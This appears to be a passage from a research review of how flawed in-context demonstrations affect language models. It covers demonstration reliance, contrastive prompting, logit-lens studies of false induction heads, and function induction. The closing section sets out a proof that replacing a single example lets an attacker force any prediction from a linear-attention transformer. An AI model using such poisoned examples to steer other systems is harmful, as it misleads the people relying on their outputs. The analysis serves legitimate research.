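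These results make studies of wrong examples harder to interpret, because making an example false usually also makes it less typical. A researcher who compares typical correct examples with atypical false ones could blame the falsehood for harm that the atypicality caused. A fairer control would be a correct example that is equally atypical.

### Whether harm grows with reliance on the examples

One way to reconcile the evidence is to suppose that a flawed example does more harm the more a model needs it. Demonstration reliance is the extent to which a model needs the demonstrations to do the task, and we can measure it by how badly the model does without them. If A is accuracy, the total loss splits into two parts:

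A(correct) − A(flawed) = (A(correct) − A(zero-shot)) + (A(zero-shot) − A(flawed))

The first term on the right is the reliance. The second is how far flawed demonstrations push the model below its zero-shot level, and it is negative if they still help. If a model ignored the flawed demonstrations, its loss would equal its reliance.

The NoRa results for GPT-3.5, with the largest number of false steps, allow a direct check. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

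| Task | Zero-shot | Correct | Flawed | Reliance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 6.0 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
| Commands to symbols | 8.8 | 32.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 10.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 28.3 | 5.7 | 17.4 |

Both kinds of addition fit this pattern well. GPT-3.5 could hardly do either without demonstrations, and demonstrations with false steps lowered its accuracy by almost exactly as much as correct ones had raised it.

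The command task fits less well, because reliance was high but most of the benefit survived. The model probably needed something other than the reasoning there. Zhou's team tested this by swapping the rationales between demonstrations, so that each question appeared with the working for another. The swap lowered the score by 11.9 points in base 9 but made no difference in the command task. The demonstrations may have helped in the command task mainly because they contained the required symbols and showed how to arrange them, and false steps leave most of that intact. Reliance therefore has to refer to the part of the example that is wrong, not to the example as a whole.

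This narrower version also fits the shift-cipher result. The example helped GPT-4 because it laid out the decoding letter by letter, and the wrong shift did not change that layout. The results of Wang and colleagues fit too, since the worked examples added only about eight points to what an instruction could achieve. Results from Flan-PaLM, a Google model whose training had included step-by-step arithmetic, give even clearer support. It scored 63.8% on GSM8K with correct reasoning, 64.4% with invalid reasoning and 64.5% with unrelated reasoning. The model had already learned the task in training, so nothing in the demonstrations made much difference.

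The results on family relations don't fit either version. GPT-3.5 scored 40.0% without any examples and gained less than six points from correct ones, but false steps lowered its score by more than seventeen. Losing the benefit of the examples can't explain a drop that large, so the false steps must have led the model away from answers it would otherwise have got right. Li and colleagues' false theories probably worked the same way, since a model that can recall the real law doesn't need examples of it.

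Qiu and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles with examples that were correct but cluttered. Larger gains from clean examples did not always come with larger losses from cluttered ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the two models that gained most from clean examples (20 and 16 points) also lost most from cluttered ones (4 and 5 points). But on the hard puzzles, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gained only 5 points from clean examples and lost 6 from cluttered ones.

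Models that rely more on demonstrations are harmed more by flawed ones partly because they have a larger gain to lose. A model that gains 39 points from demonstrations can lose all 39 when they stop working, while one that gains two can lose little more than that unless something misleads it. Low reliance is therefore good evidence that a model can do without examples, but weak evidence that bad ones won't mislead it.

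### Consistent errors and wrong answers

An error might also do more harm if all the examples share it, since the model can then copy it more easily, or if the example's answer is wrong as well as its steps. The most useful evidence on both comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They made one set of demonstrations with correct reasoning and false answers, and another with false reasoning and correct answers, and increased the number of demonstrations in the prompt to 40.

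The experiments used GSM8K, a set of questions about dates, and Coin Flip. The first two have an open range of answers. In Coin Flip, people turn a coin over or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it still shows heads, so the answer is always yes or no.

With four or five demonstrations, neither false answers nor false reasoning made much difference, which agrees with the older studies. With 40 demonstrations, each kind of error cut accuracy on GSM8K and the date questions by about half. On Coin Flip, false reasoning had little effect, but false answers caused the steepest decline in the experiment because the models had learned to give the opposite of the right answer.

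The Coin Flip result supports the idea that consistency matters. Every false answer was the reverse of the true one, so the 40 examples followed a simple rule. Yang and colleagues saw this reversal in a model with eight billion parameters, although earlier work had suggested that small models could not learn it.

The results on GSM8K support the idea less well. The false answers there were random numbers, while the false reasoning consistently swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. The random errors did about as much damage as the systematic ones. One possible reason is that the random answers also had something in common, since none of them followed from the working above it. A model could have learned from this that the final answer need not match the reasoning.

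Consistent errors sometimes do little harm, as with the shift cipher and the wrong labels used by Min and colleagues. In a task with two labels, making every label wrong consistently reverses the rule, yet the demonstrations kept most of their benefit. Consistency seems to make an error easier to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

There is less evidence that a wrong answer adds to the harm of wrong steps. NoRa's answers were all correct, but its false steps still did great damage, so a wrong answer isn't necessary for harm. Yang and colleagues changed either the answer or the steps, never both, so their results can't show whether the combination is worse.

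A small flaw in Wang and colleagues' materials gives a rough indication of whether wrong answers add to the harm. Two of the four invalid factual demonstrations also end in a wrong answer, as does one of the eight arithmetic ones (it gives 37 golf balls instead of 33). The factual set had the larger share of wrong answers, but the model lost a smaller proportion of its score there than in arithmetic. The tasks differ in too many ways for this to settle the question, but it doesn't support the idea that wrong answers add to the harm. So far, they have been shown to do harm mainly where there are few possible answers, because the model can then easily learn to reverse them.

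Reliance also explains a difference that the other factors do not. Three demonstrations with false steps ruined GPT-3.5's base-9 addition, while four or five barely affected Yang and colleagues' models on GSM8K. School word problems are far more common in training data than base-9 sums. A model's prior knowledge of a task seems to protect it from a handful of bad examples, but not always from 40.

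### Wrong examples labelled as wrong

A wrong solution can be useful if the prompt labels it as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave each demonstration two explanations, one correct and one marked as wrong. They produced the wrong one automatically by shuffling the numbers and names in the correct one. In one example, a man writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The correct explanation goes from 6 pages to 12 a week and then to 624 a year. The wrong one has him writing 624 pages a week to each friend and 12 pages a year in total.

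GPT-3.5 scored higher on all seven test sets with four such demonstrations than with ordinary worked examples. Its score rose from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. The smallest gain was four points, on a set of algebra questions.

In an earlier trial, Chia and colleagues compared five kinds of wrong explanation, and all of them helped. Invalid reasoning, the type Wang and colleagues had used, reads smoothly but doesn't make sense, and it helped least on both GSM8K and Bamboogle. It brought the GSM8K score to 76.0%, while the other four brought it to about 79 to 80%. Perhaps a jumbled explanation contrasts more clearly with the correct one.

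The size of the gains is open to question. A demonstration with two explanations is about twice as long as an ordinary one, so some of the benefit could come from the extra text. Replacing the wrong explanation with a second correct one would control for this. The ordinary worked examples also seem to have been a weak baseline for this model, since they did worse than demonstrations with no reasoning on two of the arithmetic sets.

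Zhou and colleagues later tried the contrastive method on NoRa, using their noisy rationales with one clean demonstration. GPT-3.5's accuracy on base-9 addition, averaged over the three levels of false steps, rose from 13.1% to 33.2%. The clean demonstration probably doesn't explain all of this gain, because a single clean demonstration alone gave 24.8% in a separate test. Their own remedy, which has the model rewrite the noisy rationales first, reached 53.7%. When the rationales were already clean, the contrastive method scored 44.9%, slightly below the 46.4% of ordinary prompting.

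## How a model copies an error it could have avoided

False steps led GPT-3.5 to wrong answers on questions about family relations that it would otherwise have got right. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined the internals of smaller models to find where the right answer is lost. They suspected that a model with false examples in its prompt still represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one because it imitates the examples.

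### Reading an answer from a middle layer

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds something to that list. Attention heads contribute the part that comes from earlier positions in the text. The rest comes from a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, L, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

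scores = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L)

Here h_L is the hidden state, LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size, and W_U is a fixed matrix learned in training. The model then turns the scores into probabilities.

Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, a researcher can apply the same conversion after any earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

This technique is called the logit lens (a "logit" is such a score). It gives the answer the model would produce if all the layers after ℓ added nothing. For a film review, for example, we can compare the scores of "positive" and "negative" after each layer and see at which layer one overtakes the other.

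### Fourteen tasks with permuted labels

Halawi and colleagues used 14 classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. They made the labels in the demonstrations consistently wrong. In a prompt about news, for example, every business story might be labelled "Sci/Tech" and every science story "World". For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations each. They tested 11 models, including three trained to follow instructions, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters.

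Models often favour one label whatever the question, and the scoring corrected for this. On a question with two possible labels, it counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct label a higher probability than that label's median probability across the dataset.

With 40 demonstrations, the accuracy of the six-billion-parameter GPT-J was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 when half the labels were correct. On the nine tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J was about twice as likely after 40 demonstrations as at the start to choose the specific wrong label that the permuted demonstrations implied, so the permuted labels did not simply confuse it.

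Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where this happened. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations were correct or false. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer, which in GPT-J was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 for all but two datasets. In later layers, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. They call this fall "overthinking" because the model would have done better if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

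To find the cause, they switched off different parts of the late layers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Correct labels, full model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers off | False labels, only late attention heads off | False labels, only late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
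| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the examples had false labels. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers helped almost as much, while switching off only the MLPs had little effect, so the late heads were probably what lowered accuracy.

The other two models support this less well. GPT-NeoX scored less than one point higher without its late layers, which is within the margin of error, and slightly lower without its late heads. The choice of cut-off may partly explain this, since across the 14 datasets and two toy tasks, stopping GPT-NeoX a few layers earlier beat the full model on 14 of the 16.

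Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the accuracy lost to false labels. With those layers off, the model scored 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with false ones, a gap of 16 points, compared with 28 in the full model.

### Induction heads and false induction heads

The suspicion about attention heads came from earlier work on how models repeat patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe heads that continue a sequence by finding its previous occurrence. Suppose a text reads A B C A B. The natural continuation is C, and a model can find it with two heads in different layers:

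1. At each token, a head in an earlier layer records which token came just before. The position of C now contains the information "comes after B".
2. At the second B, a head in a later layer looks for a position with that record. It finds C and raises the score of C as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues define it by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it increases the probability of that token as the next output. This works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

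In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, also notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs.

Halawi and colleagues describe "false induction heads", attention heads that can copy a wrong label from earlier examples in the same category as the query. In a toy task, the demonstrations labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the query was "beet", one head attended to the "sport" labels after the other vegetables. If such a head also raises the score of "sport", the model becomes more likely to give beet the same wrong label.

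To find these heads, the researchers gave each one a prefix-matching score. Write aᵢ for the attention that a head pays from the query to the label of demonstration i, and m for the number of possible labels. The score is

PM = (sum of aᵢ over demonstrations of the query's class) − (sum of aᵢ over all other demonstrations) / (m − 1)

A head scores high if it attends strongly to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the query and weakly to the other labels.

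Halawi and colleagues picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using only the toy task. They set those heads' output to zero and ran the model on the 14 real datasets. On average, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations, and accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only about one point. Removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random heads had no such effect.

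### What removing the heads proves

The researchers intervened on the heads instead of only observing them, so the experiment is good evidence that these heads cause some of GPT-J's errors. The result is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of heads, since they were chosen using a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals and still mattered for news stories and medical questions.

But removing the heads left about 61% of the gap. The heads also mattered less when the demonstrations were less consistently wrong. Removing them closed 31% of the gap with random labels and only 15% when half the labels were correct, and in that mixed case the gap widened on some tasks. A real set of examples with some mistakes is probably closer to the mixed case than to 40 consistent errors.

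Setting a head's output to zero is also a crude intervention. If the output is normally far from zero, this puts the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, which alone can lower accuracy. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the output with its average instead, as Gao and Gao later did in their study of newer models.

Another difficulty is that several heads may be able to do the same job. Liu studied a related failure in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using prompts in which all eight demonstrations had the label "cat" but the query described a dog. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a prompt with balanced labels restored 88% of the lost probability of "dog". Yet setting the heads that most promoted "cat" to zero did not restore "dog", and it also reduced accuracy with balanced labels. Heads can thus carry an error without being the only route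 for it, so they may still contribute to an error that persists after they are removed.

### Whether the model "knows" the right answer

The claim that a model represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one depends on four others: the model can do the task, its middle layers contain the right answer despite the false demonstrations, the logit lens is a valid way to detect that answer, and later layers replace it with the wrong one.

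GPT-J answered only 65.5% of queries correctly even when every label in the prompt was correct, so there is little evidence that it could have answered the other third or so correctly.

With false labels, GPT-J's accuracy was 47.7% at layer 16 and 37.4% in its final output. So for at least one query in ten, the top-ranked label was right at layer 16 and wrong in the output. This is solid evidence that the pattern exists, but 47.7% is far below the accuracy at the same layers with correct labels, so the false demonstrations had already caused errors on many queries by layer 16.

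The lens itself is less trustworthy than its simple formula suggests. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it systematically overrates some tokens in the middle layers. In two models, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had read last. They warn against interpreting a series of such readings as a belief that changes with new evidence. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction to the hidden state at each layer:

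scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. With this improved lens, they saw overthinking in more models, including BLOOM-560M. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the original lens, but this study isn't an independent replication because Halawi and Steinhardt also worked on it.

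Halawi and colleagues reasonably defend the logit lens. A separately trained classifier can often extract the right answer from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information. The logit lens is a stricter test because it decodes the hidden state in the same way as the model's own output step.

The correction for favoured labels weakens this defence somewhat. It compares each probability with a median over the whole dataset, which the model does not have when it answers a single query. Without the correction, accuracy in the early layers was noisier and sometimes no better than chance. A middle layer can therefore contain evidence for the right label while giving another label the highest score.

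The claim that later layers replace the right answer has the best support, since removing five late attention heads recovered part of the lost accuracy. It would be more careful to say that, for some queries, GPT-J's middle layers favour the right label and attention to false labels then overrides it. Calling this knowledge suggests that the model also recognises the demonstrations as false, which none of these experiments tested.

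### Newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021 and is tiny by current standards. Later studies have found similar behaviour in newer models, but those are also small.

Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, again with eight "cat" labels and a query about a dog. At layers 9 to 11, the model favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time, just as it did with balanced labels. By layer 14 the figure had fallen to zero, compared with 49% for balanced labels. This pattern closely fits overthinking, but Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. If the lens overrates the word "dog" at layers 9 to 11, it would show near-perfect accuracy there even if the model had not worked out the answer.

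Liu points out that any such bias would be the same for both kinds of prompt, which supports the comparison between them but doesn't show that the right answer was present. The evidence for a late override is better, because copying activations from the balanced prompt into five of the model's 16 layers recovered 89% of the lost probability, and that test did not depend on the lens. The labels in Liu's prompts could be true of their own inputs, so the failure came from one-sided examples, which were not necessarily false.

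Gao and Gao's experiment is closer to the original. They gave Qwen3 base models 12 demonstrations with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped the two words throughout. They compared the two versions to split a model's preference into a part that follows the demonstrations, R, and a part that follows the meaning of the words, P. When the labels are swapped, the two parts favor opposite labels, so the net preference for the false label is R − P. These preferences are measured in nats, as differences in the natural logarithm of probability.

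| Parameters | Follows demonstrations (R) | Follows word meaning (P) | Preference for the false label (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The smallest model found the false and true labels equally probable, while the largest made the false label nearly three times as probable as the true one. Both influences grew with model size, but that of the demonstrations grew faster. Training as an assistant did not remove the effect. In the four-billion-parameter assistant model, both influences were about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, and their ratio was nearly unchanged. It is unknown whether the trend continues far beyond eight billion parameters.

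A model that adopts a user's wrong suggestion is not necessarily copying in the sense of these experiments. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the ten attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contribute most to carrying a user's stated opinion into the answer. None of them met the standard criteria for an induction head, and they had this effect even when the opinion shared no words with the answer.

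All this work concerns short answers, usually a single label. Gao and Gao exclude long-form tasks, and Liu lists reasoning as untested. Jiao and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible when one example conflicts with many others, but only in tasks with short answers. Copying is probably more complicated when the model writes out a rationale, because it runs through all its layers again for every token and can read its own earlier steps. One copied step, such as "write 0, carry 1", could lead to a wrong answer even if every later step followed correctly from it.

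### Copying or doing a different task

Copying can't explain every error. A model that picks up decimal addition from the flawed base-9 demonstration answers 120. That number appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must have applied a rule.

This suggests that the model may instead be inferring from the demonstrations that the user wants a different task, such as decimal addition or sorting with swapped labels, and doing that task correctly. Its answer would then be wrong only because the user wanted something else.

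Researchers can count copying a flipped label as an error or as successful learning. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) used consistently flipped labels, much like Halawi and colleagues, but counted the flipped answer as correct. By that standard, every model in the study learned from the demonstrations. One was Mamba2, which replaces attention with another mechanism, so attention heads cannot be the only way to pick up a false pairing.

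The best evidence that models can infer a rule comes from a task that they can't solve by copying. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, showed models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked them to solve a new one. In their main test, the expected answer never appeared among the examples. All six models could do the task to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

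Ye and colleagues then traced the extra 1 in Gemma-2 9B. They propose that early layers compute the ordinary sum, and heads at each demonstration's answer detect that it is one more than expected. At the new sum, six late heads retrieve this difference and add it. This resembles an induction head, but it carries an operation instead of a token. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of those six heads with their outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time.

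This changes how we should interpret a right answer in the middle layers. A model that works this way has to reach 6 before it can answer 7 for 3 + 3. Similarly, a model that sorts news with swapped labels may first identify a business story as business and then swap the label. The right answer in the middle would then be a normal step in an unusual task, not a sign that the model recognised an error. Liu argues that a model inferring the task would never compute the right answer and then discard it, but off-by-one addition is a task where doing so would be useful.

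Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model was only relabelling, that is, learning new names for the classes, by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". If it was, they reasoned, the middle layers should look the same for both sets of labels. Instead, stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy only with the real words. But the test can't rule out a two-step process. The model could first arrive at "positive" and then convert it to "A", and a lens that compares only the scores of "A" and "B" would not detect the first step in the middle layers.

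Other results fit the rival account poorly. Random and half-correct labels don't define any consistent alternative task, yet both lowered GPT-J's accuracy. Small models also tend to follow neither task consistently. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they followed inverted labels in only about 52% of predictions on two sets of film reviews, which is close to chance. The same study reports a "semantic override rate" that has to be zero, because it counts predictions that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. The zero is therefore not evidence, as the study claims, that the models never learned the inverted rule.

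The two accounts are hard to tell apart for tasks with a fixed set of labels. A head that looks up the label attached to vegetables and repeats "sport" performs the relabelled task, whether or not anything in the model represents that task as a whole. Gao and Gao found only this kind of lookup in their models and no step that resembled fitting a rule. The accounts differ clearly when the model has to compute the answer, and in those tasks the evidence favours an inferred rule, at least for simple operations.

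*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also suggests that models infer the task from the examples. It finds that few-shot performance depends more on function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the whole task to the query, than on induction heads, especially in larger models.

The rules that models infer can be rough. Ye and colleagues gave 32 correct examples of base-8 addition to Gemma-2 9B. In base 8, a decimal sum needs adjusting only if a column reaches eight. The model changed digits in 7% of the sums that needed no adjustment, and it made the right adjustment in only about 15% of the sums that needed one. Ye and colleagues conclude that it had learned something like "add 2" but not when to do so. An error that occurs only under certain conditions may be similarly hard for such a model to learn from examples.

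The six heads that added the extra 1 also contributed to correct answers in base 8 and in a letter-shifting cipher, and accuracy on both tasks fell when the researchers disabled them. Disabling the heads that pass on false examples could therefore also make a model worse at following correct examples of an unfamiliar task.

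## How few flawed examples are enough

In most of the experiments described so far, many or all of the demonstrations were wrong. A real collection of examples is more likely to contain only occasional errors. In some tests, a single wrong example out of eight lowered accuracy, while in others accuracy stayed fairly high even when nearly half the labels were false.

### One wrong example against seven correct ones

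Jiao and colleagues studied the effect of a single wrong example in the task with hidden arithmetic operations. Each example shows two digits with a question mark between them, followed by a result. The question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the query has two new digits. In a second task, the examples translate made-up words. Three of them might translate "zandolex" as purple and one as blue, and the model must then say what colour a "zandolex" object is.

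Models can't do either task without examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the operator task when every example is correct. Guessing among three operators would give about 33%.

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 | 83 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 90 | 91 |

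Jiao and colleagues then changed one example to follow a different operator, tried this at each position, and compared the result with the correct version of the same prompt. For operator prompts with four examples, they made 720 comparisons per model, covering 60 queries, four positions and three trials. The wrong example lowered accuracy by up to 58 points on the operator task, and by 16 points on average over all cases in both tasks. It still lowered accuracy in prompts with eight examples, where the other seven were correct.

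The new mistakes mostly followed the wrong example. Among the operator answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B came from applying the minority operator. A model that dropped the right operator and picked one of the other two at random would match the minority operator about half the time, so the wrong example clearly had an influence, but a smaller one than it appears from these percentages.

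The scoring may have exaggerated the losses somewhat. Each response, including the reasoning before the answer, was limited to 2,048 tokens. If a response contained no marked answer, the scoring program could use the last number in it instead. A model that reasoned longer about the conflict between examples could therefore run out of tokens and be marked wrong for the last number it had written. The prompt also didn't warn that an example might be wrong, and a model that treated them all as correct would find no operator that fit them.

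### What an ideal reasoner would answer

Suppose seven examples fit addition, such as 3 ? 4 = 7 and 8 ? 5 = 13, and one fits multiplication, 3 ? 5 = 15. The query is 6 ? 2, so the answer is 8 if the rule is addition and 12 if it is multiplication. Suppose also that the two rules are equally likely at the start, and that each example has a 10% chance of following the other rule by mistake. Then

P(examples | addition) = 0.9⁷ × 0.1

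P(examples | multiplication) = 0.1⁷ × 0.9

Dividing the first by the second gives (0.9 / 0.1)⁶ = 9⁶ = 531,441. Each example that fits addition multiplies the odds of addition by nine, and the one that fits multiplication divides them by nine. An ideal reasoner would therefore favour addition by 531,441 to 1 and answer 8. With three examples against one, the odds would still be 9², or 81 to 1.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed error rate. If 40% of examples were wrong, seven examples against one would still favour addition by about 11 to 1. At any error rate above zero and below 50%, a reasoner that always picks the more probable rule would answer 8 every time, so the wrong example should not lower its accuracy.

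The models fell far short of this. In a separate measurement, Jiao and colleagues asked the models for the name of the operator instead of the result and used the logit lens to read its probability at each layer. With three examples for the right operator and one for another, the right operator had a probability of 0.39 in the last layer and the other had 0.22. An ideal reasoner would arrive at these odds, which are less than 2 to 1, only if it expected about 43% of examples to be wrong. This estimate is rough because the odds probably vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

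Such odds could also arise if a model gives more weight to some examples than to others. If its answer depends mainly on one or two of the eight examples, a wrong example in one of those positions can outweigh a majority of correct ones elsewhere.

### Position and attention heads

The same change did more harm at some positions than at others. Order shouldn't matter in these tasks, because the examples are independent and equally informative.

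Jiao and colleagues propose that the failure has two phases, conflict creation and conflict resolution. In the early and middle layers, the model encodes both rules. In the late layers, it selects one and sometimes gives the minority rule too much weight.

Their evidence for the first phase comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that they trained to detect from a model's hidden state whether a given operator occurs among the examples. With one wrong example in the prompt, the probes detected both operators, most clearly in the early and middle layers. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the probes' training data included prompts in which only one of the four examples used the operator, so the probes had learned to detect a single occurrence. The results show that the hidden state contains information about both operators, but the model may not be treating them as competing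 answers.

The logit lens gives better evidence for the second phase. The probabilities of both operators stayed close to zero until the late layers and then rose together.

To find the components responsible, Jiao and colleagues looked for two kinds of attention heads, which they call vulnerability heads and susceptible heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to one position and change their output sharply when the example there becomes wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, are the ones whose support for the right operator over the minority one drops most when a wrong example appears. They resemble the false induction heads that Halawi and colleagues found.

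The researchers then disabled five, eight or ten heads of each kind. The table shows each model's largest relative improvement in accuracy on operator prompts with a wrong example. A gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%.

| Model | Vulnerability heads disabled | Susceptible heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
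| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

Disabling random heads lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 4.9%, so the chosen heads contribute to the errors. But the gains from disabling the chosen heads are erratic and small next to an average loss of 16 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling five vulnerability heads made no difference, while disabling eight gave the 11.1% gain. Most of the harm probably comes from somewhere else, or from many heads at once.

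The late heads seem less specific to one task than the early ones. In Qwen3-4B, the operator and made-up-word tasks shared 10 of their 20 most susceptible heads but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Disabling vulnerability heads also reduced the variance in harm across positions by 12 to 23%.

### One wrong example in ten with larger models

The largest of these four models has only eight billion parameters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, ran a similar test on much larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model ten examples of a hidden rule and told it that some might be wrong. The model had to write the rule as a short computer program and passed only if the program got all ten new cases right.

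Two of the tasks used ciphers. One was the shift (or Caesar) cipher, and the other was Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. A third task used operations on lists of numbers, such as sorting or reversing them. In all three, the wrong examples contained random errors. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved when they had to write the program without reasoning first.

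| Task | Model | No wrong examples | One of ten wrong | Three of ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | GPT-4o | 68.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| Caesar cipher | DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 11.0 |
| Atbash cipher | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 34.7 | 22.7 |
| Atbash cipher | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| List operations | GPT-4o | 39.9 | 36.9 | 26.1 |
| List operations | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 30.5 |

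On the Caesar cipher, one wrong example cut DeepSeek-V3's score in half and raised GPT-4o's by seven points. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this difference, with DeepSeek-V3's score falling only from 84.5% to 80.5%.

Li and colleagues also used base-9 addition, where the wrong example was an ordinary decimal sum, like 86 + 57 = 143. DeepSeek-V3 could not solve this task without reasoning. With reasoning, it solved 81.5% of the problems when all the examples were correct and 67.5% when one was wrong. Accuracy fell more than on either cipher, possibly because a decimal sum follows a familiar rule, unlike a few random letters in a cipher example.

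An average can stay the same while individual answers change. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 Atbash problems both with and without a wrong example. But with the wrong example, it failed 15 problems that it had solved without it, and solved 15 that it had failed. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. The wrong example more clearly did harm on list operations. Of 250 list-operation problems, the model failed 25 that it had solved without the example, and solved only 6 that it had failed.

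### A model that one example can control

In the operator task, a wrong example pulls the model towards one particular wrong answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can get any answer from a much simpler model, a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, by replacing one example. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which normally turns a head's attention scores into positive weights that add up to one.

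The model's task is linear regression. A prompt contains M examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, and all the labels follow a hidden rule y = w · x. The model must predict the label of a new input, x_query. Earlier work showed that a model of this kind, when trained on the task, learns to do the equivalent of one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent starts with a guess for w and adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error on the examples.

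The theorem follows from writing out that one step. Suppose the inputs are single numbers. The average error for a guess w is

L(w) = (1 / 2M) · Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)²

At the starting guess w = 0, the slope of L is −(1/M) · Σ xᵢyᵢ. Moving against the slope with step size η gives

w = (η / M) · Σ xᵢyᵢ

and the prediction is

ŷ = (η / M) · Σ xᵢyᵢ · x_query

Take four examples that all have x = 1 and y = 2, with x_query = 1 and η = 1. The prediction is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2, which is correct. If we change one label to 34, the prediction becomes (34 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 10.

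We can also choose the prediction t first and solve for the altered label, which has to be M · t minus the sum of the other labels. Here that is 40 − 6 = 34. This works for any t because the model adds up the examples and nothing limits the size of a label. Changing the input also works, since an example with x = 17 and y = 2 contributes the same 34 to the sum.

With inputs of several dimensions, a learned matrix W takes the place of η, and the altered label is

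y_adv = (M · t − Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_query) / (x_advᵀ W x_query)

where the sum runs over the unaltered examples and x_adv is the input that goes with the altered label. The formula fails only if the denominator is zero, which has probability zero when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The result holds at every stage of training and for an example at any position.

Adding correct examples doesn't prevent the attack. With 40 examples instead of four, the attacker needs a label of 322 to get the same prediction of 10. Such a label is easier to notice, but the model can't reject it.

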